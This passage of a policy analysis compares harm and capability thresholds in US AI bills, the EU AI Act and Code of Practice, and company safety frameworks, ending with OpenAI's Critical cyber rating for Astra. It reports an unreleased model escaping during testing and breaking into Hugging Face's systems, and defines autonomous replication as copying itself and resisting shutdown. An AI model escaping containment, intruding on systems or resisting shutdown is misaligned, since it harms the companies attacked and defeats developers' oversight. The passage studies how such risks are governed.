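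Representative Lori Trahan later revised FRONTIER without its original Republican co-lead, Jay Obernolte. Targeted News Service carried announcements of two other proposals: the SAFE AI Act's draft text on 2 December and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act on 3 December. In his release, Schiff promised oversight of the most advanced AI development.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe its emergency power without a numerical threshold. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that the government could stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This phrase sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so it could cover an attack likely to kill 30 people this week. But because the danger must be both serious and immediate, it might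 exclude a much worse attack that was a year away.

SAFE would also regulate AI outside emergencies. Hashim and colleagues report that models would have to meet government safety standards, and that the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let the department's AI evaluation centre limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, even before anyone had shown that a particular model was likely to cause harm. Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would begin almost immediately.

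MONITOR would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. Unresolved questions about whether a model is dangerous would therefore tend to delay its release, much as they do under a "cannot rule out" standard. Under FRONTIER's emergency power, by contrast, a model stays in use until the Secretary finds a reason to stop it.

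### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Their developers must test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three features, all of which are necessary:

1. The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
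2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects.
3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses and users that build on a model or use products made with it.

The second feature contains an "or", so negative effects on any one of public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole are enough. The Act describes even a threat to life as an impact on a market because the EU adopted it mainly under its power to regulate the internal market.

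None of the three features has a numerical threshold, so a developer cannot conclude that a foreseeable accident falls just below the definition because it would kill 49 people. An official who wants to intervene has to argue that the impact would be significant.

Under Article 51, a model enters this class if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The second is that the European Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

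A developer whose model reaches the EU's compute cut-off must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but it has the burden of proof. The EU's cut-off is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities in the EU, but SB 53 does not cover it.

Under the second route, the Commission considers seven criteria in Annex XIII, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the results of capability tests and the number of users. Not all seven have to be high, and no single one is decisive. The Act presumes a high impact on the market, one of the criteria, if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission can use this route for a small but unusually capable model. No California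 official has a similar power under SB 53, since the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions.

### "Serious and irreversible" incidents

Once a model is in use, the AI Act applies a much lower threshold. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
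- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death meets the threshold, so the water company's mistake would count if the model led to it even indirectly. The rights clause sets no minimum severity or number of people affected, but damage to infrastructure must meet two criteria.

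If an AI system shuts down a region's electricity for nine hours and engineers then restore it completely, the disruption is serious but reversible, so it does not meet the infrastructure clause. The blackout may still be a serious incident for another reason, such as a patient dying when a ventilator fails or a power surge destroying expensive machinery. The word "and" therefore matters most when a large failure causes great inconvenience but no serious injury or lasting damage. If the drafters had written "serious or irreversible", the blackout would have counted, but the permanent loss of one minor maintenance record might have counted too.

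The irreversibility requirement is also hard to apply before the reporting deadline. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of systemic-risk models two days to report this kind of disruption, compared with ten days for a death. Engineers may not know within two days whether they can repair a damaged network. A cautious developer would report before it was certain, but one that waited for proof that the damage was irreversible could argue that the event did not yet meet the definition.

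### How the Code of Practice identifies systemic risks

Independent experts drafted the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter sets out a procedure for applying the definition of systemic risk. A developer first lists risks that its model might create for health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, then examines their characteristics and decides which are systemic.

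Under the Code's procedure, a risk qualifies only if it has all three essential characteristics: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale along the value chain. These match the three parts of the Act's definition.

Six other characteristics only contribute to the judgement:

- The risk grows with a model's capabilities or appears only in the most capable models.
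- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise too quickly for safeguards to keep up.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- Its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionately large effects.

The Code sets no minimum number of contributing characteristics. A risk with five of the six but only two of the three essential characteristics is not systemic, while one with all three essential characteristics can be systemic even if its effects are slow and reversible. Irreversibility can strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic but is not required, so duration matters much less here than in Additional Protocol I.

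Developers do not have to apply this procedure to four risks, because the Code names them outright and requires every signatory to assess them:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which include making it significantly easier for people to cause attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks.
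- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

If N means that a risk is on this list, and E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the essential characteristics, the developer must treat a risk as systemic when:

N ∨ (E₁ ∧ E₂ ∧ E₃)

Because these risks are named in a list, a developer cannot end its analysis of biological weapons by disputing whether they would significantly affect the EU market. The developer still has to assess how likely and how severe the danger from its own model is. Three of the four risks overlap with the conduct in SB 53. The fourth, manipulation, does not, although a model acting without human oversight could commit what SB 53 calls theft by false pretense if it deceived people into handing over property.

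### The formulas, and arguments over where to set the bar

The table gives the central formula of each rule, leaving out exclusions and the requirements on foreseeability and causation.

| Rule | Harm or danger | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE as amended (New York) | (More than 50 killed or seriously injured **or** over $1 billion in property damage) **and** a single incident **and** (weapon help **or** an unsupervised cyberattack or crime **or** evading control) | Over 10²⁶ operations; for the heavier duties, **and** revenue over $500 million |
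| RAISE as first passed | (At least 100 killed or seriously injured **or** at least $1 billion in damage) **and** (a weapon **or** an unsupervised crime) | Over 10²⁶ operations **and** over $100 million in computing costs |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties from a weapon **or** ((mass casualties **or** at least $500 million in damage) **and** (cyberattacks on infrastructure **or** a crime with limited oversight)) **or** comparable grave harm | Over 10²⁶ operations **and** over $100 million in computing costs |
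| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | SB 53's amounts **and** a single incident **and** (weapon help, including cyber weapons, **or** an unsupervised cyberattack or crime **or** evading control); for emergency orders, **and** imminent | Over 10²⁶ operations; for the heavier duties, **and** revenue **and** spending |
| SAFE AI Act | For emergency orders, danger that is serious **and** immediate | Frontier models |
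| MONITOR Act | Release requires approval | Advanced models |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Specific to high-impact capabilities **and** significant market impact (through reach **or** negative effects) **and** able to spread at scale | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, **or** a Commission decision |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Death or serious harm to health **or** (serious **and** irreversible disruption of infrastructure) **or** a breach of rights law **or** serious harm to property or the environment | AI systems; developers of systemic-risk models must report |
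| EU Code of Practice | One of four named risks **or** all three essential characteristics | Signatories with systemic-risk models |

Newsom objected more to which models SB 1047 covered than to its harm threshold. In the veto message, which the California State Assembly (2025) quotes in its July analysis of SB 53, the governor warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later Newsom signed SB 53 with the same compute cut-off. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report, so it is less of a burden when a covered model turns out to be harmless, but it still doesn't cover dangerous models below the cut-off.

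The legislature also had to decide how much evidence to wait for before acting. An earlier California State Assembly analysis cites the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report warns that acting early on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. This warning supports low thresholds for reporting, since reports supply the missing evidence and take modest effort. FRONTIER is more consistent with this reasoning than SB 53, under which most incidents become reportable only after somebody has been hurt.

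Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects less to the figures in California's law than to the requirements attached to them. The group wanted a ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and agencies with the power to set binding standards. It also criticised SB 53 for relying on an annual report to keep the law up to date. It considered New York's RAISE Act a better template, but the 2026 amendments later replaced much of that act with California's text.

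The figure of 50 people caused a public dispute only when Anthropic used it in its draft federal bill. Tech Times UK reports that critics accused technology firms of dictating "acceptable body counts". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that the draft's wording mirrors California's. FRONTIER's July text has the same two amounts. An objection to the number itself would also apply to the state laws and FRONTIER.

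A stronger objection is that Anthropic's draft uses the number to limit what the state can do to protect people. Under SB 53, a risk to more than 50 people obliges a company to plan and publish, whereas under the draft the government could not block a model without showing such a risk. The draft also covers fewer causes of harm than FRONTIER, and biological weapons are the only weapons of mass destruction on its list. Hashim calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thinks it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under current law. The company has said it will revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

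European drafters chose flexibility over the certainty of a number. The AI Act's recitals state that the compute cut-off should change as technology does, and that the Commission needs the power to designate models that the cut-off misses. The Code names only four risks, and Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the drafting process in 2025 because it thought the text neglected threats to reliable information. Signatories must consider such threats under the Code's general procedure, but can set them aside if they find that any one essential characteristic is missing. They cannot do this with the four named risks.

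## How AI companies decide which risks their safety policies cover

An AI company's frontier safety policy, its published rules for managing severe risks, usually works in two stages. The company first selects the risks it will track. It then sets capability thresholds for them, tests its models, and adds safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. If the company doesn't select a risk, it sets no threshold for it, so no test result can trigger safeguards against that risk.

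Companies can choose which risks their own safety policies cover, but the EU's Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI has published the rule it uses to choose.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety policy, tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

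1. Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: there is a plausible threat model (an account of how the harm would come about) that ends in severe harm.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI.
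5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

The rule is conjunctive, with a choice inside the last criterion:

Plausible ∧ Measurable ∧ Severe ∧ Net new ∧ (Instantaneous ∨ Irremediable)

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability counts as relevant to risk only if it meets all five criteria, but this applies only to the tracked categories. OpenAI can put a capability that fails a criterion into a "research category", where it studies the danger and works on tests without yet setting thresholds.

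### The alternatives inside the criteria

OpenAI's severity threshold is itself disjunctive. A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Deaths and grave injuries count together, so 1,500 of each would probably qualify, but a single poisoning that killed 400 people would not.

OpenAI's cut-offs for casualties and financial damage are far above those in American law. If "thousands" of casualties means at least 2,000, the first is about 40 times California's. If "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, the second is about 200 times California's. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.

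The "net new" criterion compares what people can do with frontier AI to what they could do without it. An old kind of disaster can still qualify if AI would make it possible on a larger scale, for a less capable attacker or at a lower cost. Suppose that only governments could make a certain nerve agent in 2021, and that a model would let a chemistry student make it. The risk would be net new because someone who couldn't make the weapon before now could. The baseline excludes all frontier AI, so OpenAI can't drop a risk under this criterion merely because a competitor's model already creates it.

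Harm meets the last criterion if it is either instantaneous or impossible to fix, so the criterion excludes only harm that is both slow and fixable. A cyberattack that stops a country's banks for two days and costs $300 billion meets it because the harm is instantaneous, even if engineers restore every account. A released pathogen that spreads for a year causes slow harm, but it meets the criterion if doctors have no vaccine or treatment. The Decoder describes the new focus as "severe, novel, and irreversible harm", which omits the instantaneous alternative and would exclude the attack on the banks.

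OpenAI asks whether people feel the harm immediately once the outcome is "realized". As with "lasting" in the environmental treaties, the answer can depend on what a drafter measures. If the outcome is the release of a pathogen, most of the deaths come much later. If the outcome is the deaths, the harm is always immediate, and the criterion excludes very little.

### Criteria about harm and criteria about knowledge

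Two of OpenAI's criteria describe the harm itself, which must be severe and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" describes what AI adds to the harm. "Plausible" and "measurable" describe what people know about the danger. The severity criterion partly depends on knowledge too, because OpenAI needs a plausible threat model before it can call a risk severe.

Under OpenAI's rule, being unable to measure a danger is a reason not to track it. A risk could be worse than every tracked category and still go untracked because nobody had designed a good test. The environmental treaties have no such criterion. Uncertainty about how long the damage would last made it hard to apply Additional Protocol I to Kuwait, but better evidence could have settled the question without changing what the rule required.

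Requiring all five makes such omissions more likely. Suppose a dangerous capability has an 80% chance of passing each of the five criteria when OpenAI reviews it. If the chances are independent, it has about a 33% chance of passing all five (0.8⁵). The true figure would probably be higher, since "plausible" and "severe" overlap so much that a capability that passes one will usually pass the other.

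There is still a good reason to require that risks be measurable. The second stage of the policy depends on tests, and without them OpenAI couldn't tell when a risk had reached the threshold for safeguards. But measurability affects when a company can set a threshold, not how much a risk matters. OpenAI uses its research categories to keep these two questions separate. For these categories, it promises to develop threat models and tests, and to share summaries with the public "where feasible", but it sets no deadline.

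### What the 2025 revision changed

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk. The April 2025 revision kept cybersecurity as a single category, split two others (model autonomy and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), and removed persuasion.

| Category in 2023 | Place after April 2025 | OpenAI's reason for the change |
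|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | No change of place |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological made a research category | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and autonomous replication made research categories | The threat models for the last two are not mature enough |
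| Persuasion | Removed | It does not fit the definition of severe harm, and many of the problems need solutions from society |

Nuclear weapons show most clearly how the knowledge criteria work. A nuclear explosion would far exceed the severity criterion, but a conjunctive rule requires a risk to meet every criterion. OpenAI's main difficulty is measurement, because the law restricts the information and equipment needed for a proper test. OpenAI also mentions physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which affect whether the risk is plausible. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and says it will consult the US government on how to assess the risk.

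Autonomous replication is the ability of a model to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and to commit crimes that together amount to severe harm. OpenAI's definition includes only models that do this "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". A model that stole computing power by hacking would therefore fall under cybersecurity instead. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it makes the category narrow, since hacking is probably one of the likelier ways for a model to gain unauthorized access to servers. OpenAI plans to make replication a tracked category if the threat model matures.

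These moves affect which safeguards a model needs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model causes harm by acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's table of thresholds confirms this. A model with strong abilities in biology needs protection against malicious users, and one that greatly speeds up AI research needs better security. The entry on long-range autonomy would require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches a threshold in any tracked category, but OpenAI lists this only as a "potential response".

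### The dispute over persuasion

Persuasion is the only 2023 category that OpenAI removed altogether. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, OpenAI says it will instead handle the risk by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. It also investigates influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion).

OpenAI's argument is reasonable for most of the harms people worry about. A campaign of false news stories might damage an election, but it would be hard to show that it had killed thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The effects would also be slow, and people could correct some of the lies. Testing a model before release may reveal little about such a campaign, because its success depends on how many accounts the attackers control and how platforms and voters respond.

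The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument "entirely unpersuasive", objecting in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI still has its own responsibility even if society also needs to act. He points to the highest persuasion threshold in the first version, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, a much greater power than writing good propaganda. Such a model could talk a laboratory worker into handing over a pathogen or an engineer into shutting down a power grid, and the harm could then be severe, new and immediate.

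Whether persuasion meets OpenAI's criteria therefore depends on how strong a form one considers. OpenAI seems to have judged persuasion by its ordinary forms, although it judges biology by the worst that a model might make possible. Difficulty measuring persuasion can't explain its removal either, since OpenAI tested for it under the first version and rated GPT-4o a medium risk in 2024. Doubts about whether almost irresistible persuasion is possible would be a better reason. But similar doubts led OpenAI to make autonomous replication a research category, and it could have done the same with persuasion. Mowshowitz quotes the same recommendation from OpenAI's o3 model.

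### A second framework with a much lower figure

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. In the accompanying post, OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI now uses both policies, which select risks differently.

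| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Thousands killed or gravely injured | More than 50 killed |
| Financial harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | $1 billion of property damage or losses |
| Single incident | Not mentioned | Required for these figures |
| Manipulation | Left out | Included, but without capability levels |
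| Nuclear weapons | Research category | Included with biological and chemical weapons, but without levels of their own |
| Loss of control | Only self-improvement tracked | Included, with mostly provisional levels |
| Models covered | Any new release with a plausible chance of reaching an unaddressed threshold | Models that the two laws cover |

Both documents use the phrase "severe harm", but they attach very different amounts to it. The newer document gives its figures as examples of what systemic risk includes, so they may not be a strict minimum. Its figures also differ slightly from California's, because OpenAI's figure of more than 50 covers only deaths, not serious injuries.

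The older framework is not stricter in every respect. Suppose criminals use a model to carry out 1,000 cyberattacks that cost $300 million each. The $300 billion total meets the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, which does not require the harm to come from a single incident. OpenAI seems to intend this, because it lists a large increase in the volume of existing attacks among its cyber risks. Each attack alone is too small to meet the newer framework's figures.

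The much lower harm figures have had little effect on what triggers safeguards. The newer framework sorts models into three tiers for each risk except manipulation. For biological and chemical weapons, the upper two tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's two capability thresholds almost word for word, and the top tier for cyberattacks does the same. A model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon reaches the same level under both documents, whether the company is worried about 51 deaths or 5,000. This may be sensible for pathogens, since anyone able to kill 51 people with one might well kill thousands, but a lower harm threshold does not by itself make a company act earlier.

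OpenAI's framework covers manipulation again because the European code names it. OpenAI still thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The framework calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but is still at an early stage of working out how to assess this one. There is still no level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI has to do anything in particular.

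### How other companies choose

OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, partly informed its criteria. Meta listed four: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI made two main changes. It replaced Meta's "catastrophic", described in words such as "devastating", with "severe" and gave figures for it, which makes the rule easier to check. It also added "measurable" as a separate criterion, which makes the rule harder to satisfy, although Meta already asked for threat scenarios that it could simulate.

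Meta first described the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as a major cyberattack or the spread of a biological weapon, and then asked what a model would need to be able to do to cause them. OpenAI's categories, by contrast, are areas of ability. An approach based on outcomes can include any ability that leads to one of those outcomes, even persuasion, but it may miss disasters nobody has thought to describe.

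Anthropic has also left persuasion out, but for a different reason. Its October 2024 policy, which it has since revised, set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, and listed cyber operations for further study. Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include. OpenAI's objection was mainly about the size and kind of harm. Better research would therefore answer Anthropic's objection, but it would not answer OpenAI's unless it showed that persuasion could lead to thousands of casualties or an enormous financial loss.

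In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new category covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) says that the framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity", and that it sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026, it added another kind of threshold, the "tracked capability level", in some domains.

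A Chinese framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has a longer list of risks. The laboratory's first tests under the framework covered seven areas, including persuasion, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. In each area, the laboratory set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. Most of the models it tested crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The tests weaken the case for leaving persuasion out because nobody can measure it, although they may be crude, and shifting people's opinions in an experiment is far from causing a disaster.

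AI companies agree more on how to handle a risk than on how to choose which risks to cover. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists nine features that the policies tend to share, including capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policy. The list does not include a rule for selecting risks, and METR notes that each policy reflects a distinct approach.

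SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. No company scored above 35%. One of the most common weaknesses was that companies did not search systematically for risks they had not already thought of. Criteria like OpenAI's do not help find such risks, because they can only sort risks that somebody has already proposed. A company would need another method to find them, such as letting outsiders explore a model without telling them which dangers to test for.

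### The planned rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. During testing, one of its unreleased models had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found signs that another model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest cyber threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

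OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promises a framework that brings safeguards together across training and release, but does not mention the five criteria. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new safety practices. The selection of risks had not visibly changed by 17 November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assessed two new models in the same three tracked categories. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes ratings from the system card that also use the existing capability thresholds.

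Some of the new safeguards already apply without a specific risk being selected first. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model can use tools, if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. Because the requirement depends on the model's overall capability and what it can use, OpenAI does not first have to show that a particular danger is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. This monitoring can catch a model that undermines its safeguards, an ability that the 2025 framework lists only as a research category. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

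## How AI capability thresholds are crossed, and when duties may be relaxed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, such as terrorism with known pathogens. It reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and even while it is developing a Critical one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to a model called Astra, which it released two days later.

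### From a test score to a duty

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Testers use a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and give it the best available tools, to learn what a determined attacker could do with it. Before each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. If the group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how it might cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this and how much risk would remain. The group then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's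 leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

A test score alone doesn't create a duty. The group may conclude that a model with low scores is below the threshold, but it doesn't have to. If a model scores high, the group still weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were. For example, it could rate a model below High if the model did well on a written test of laboratory skills but experts then found that its advice would fail in a real laboratory. This discretion helps to correct for crude tests, but it means outsiders can't work out OpenAI's duties from published scores alone. The people using the discretion also lead a company that wants to release the model.

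Under its rules, OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out. It also starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

### The "or" in each Critical level

All three of OpenAI's Critical levels have two alternatives, and a model that meets either one reaches the level.

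| Area | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | With the right equipment, it completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | It finds unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develops working ways to exploit them, without human intervention | It devises and carries out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |
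| AI self-improvement | It is a superhuman research scientist | It produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months |

The cybersecurity threshold is mixed because each of its alternatives contains several requirements. Suppose a model finds serious flaws in dozens of hardened systems, meaning systems their owners have strengthened against attack, but needs an engineer to complete one step of every attack. It does not meet the first alternative because a human has to intervene, or the second because it needs more than a high-level goal. OpenAI could still rate it High, since automating most of the work would remove a bottleneck for attackers.

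The biology thresholds leave a gap between High and Critical. High covers models that help novices make known threats, and the first Critical alternative covers models that help experts develop new ones. A model that helps an expert make a known pathogen faster meets neither, unless it can do the whole job alone. OpenAI could argue that such a model adds less danger because experts can already make known threats, but experts also benefit from speed and secrecy, and more people could do the work with help than without it.

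The "or" in OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement protects against a late warning. The threshold can be met by a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, or by a sustained fivefold increase in research speed, which it calls a lagging indicator. If a laboratory had to wait for four months of research at five times the old speed, it would make 20 months' worth of progress before the model counted as Critical. The leading indicator could apply much sooner, although OpenAI would need a convincing way to tell that a research scientist is superhuman.

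### Conditions hidden in a single sentence

A threshold can also require several things at once without listing them as separate criteria. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) sets a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and then deploy, known types of chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a comparable threshold for models that help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

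| Requirement | OpenAI, High | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Amount of help | "Meaningful" | "Significant" | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Compared with what | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No year in the threshold | No year in the threshold |
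| What the help must achieve | Creating a known threat | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Severe harm in the company's reference scenarios |

A model has to meet every requirement in a column, so each column is a conjunctive threshold. Because the requirements differ, a model can reach one company's threshold without reaching another's. A model that greatly helps a trained but poorly funded virologist and is useless to a novice would stay below OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds, which depend on training, but might reach Google DeepMind's, which depends on resources. A model that helps a novice make a weapon but not release it could reach OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's.

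The choice of baseline can matter even more. If a company compares each model only with what people can already use, including its rivals' models, a series of small increases in risk might never count as significant. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10% more likely than the one before. After ten releases, an attack is about 160% more likely. OpenAI avoids this by comparing every model with the tools available in 2021.

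Companies also often revise the wording of these thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

### Astra, from August to September 2026

OpenAI released its first model with a High cybersecurity rating in February 2026 and later gave the same rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level in Astra, which was still in development. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments.

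OpenAI therefore acted before it had a firm rating. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and limited the model's access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions.

By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It was responding to the Hugging Face break-in as well as the evidence about Astra. Some training and testing of Astra continued because that work already met the new requirements.

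OpenAI applies a version of "cannot rule out" to individual alerts too. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that its safeguards were good enough for release. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post of 3 September, a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days.

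### Which alternative the evidence met

OpenAI needed to show only one of the two cybersecurity alternatives, and its published evidence mainly concerns the first, finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. On that test, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

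The threshold requires "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only a few. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, broadens the evidence somewhat. It reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser component and a mobile device. On Irregular's main set of 226 challenges, which use real software and hardware, Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

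OpenAI's threshold requires "hardened" systems, without the word "fully". The rating is reasonable if a well-protected commercial browser is enough, but doubtful if a system has to be among the best defended in the world. The "or" does not avoid this problem, because both alternatives include the same requirement. If X and Y stand for the other requirements of each alternative and T means that the targets count as hardened:

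(X ∧ T) ∨ (Y ∧ T) is the same as T ∧ (X ∨ Y)

A company disputing a Critical rating could therefore defeat both alternatives by contesting that one word. In this case the company that wrote the threshold read it broadly, against its own commercial interest.

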